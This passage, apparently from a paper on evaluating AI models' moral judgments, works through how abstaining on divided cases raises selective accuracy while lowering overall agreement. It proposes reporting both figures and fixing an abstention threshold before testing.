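The third objection is that developers can raise their reported accuracy by declining hard cases. In the 95/60 example, abstaining on the divided half raises agreement with a random person from 77.5% to 95% on the answered cases. If random reviewers decide the other half, agreement over all cases is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.52 = 73.5\%$, which is lower than if the model had never abstained. Someone who accepts the third premise may find this four-point loss acceptable, but they should know about it, and reporting overall accuracy next to selective accuracy would show it. The people responsible can also set the rule for moral abstention before testing, for instance by referring every pair on which fewer than 65% of surveyed people agree, so that developers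 have less room to drop the cases their model gets wrong.
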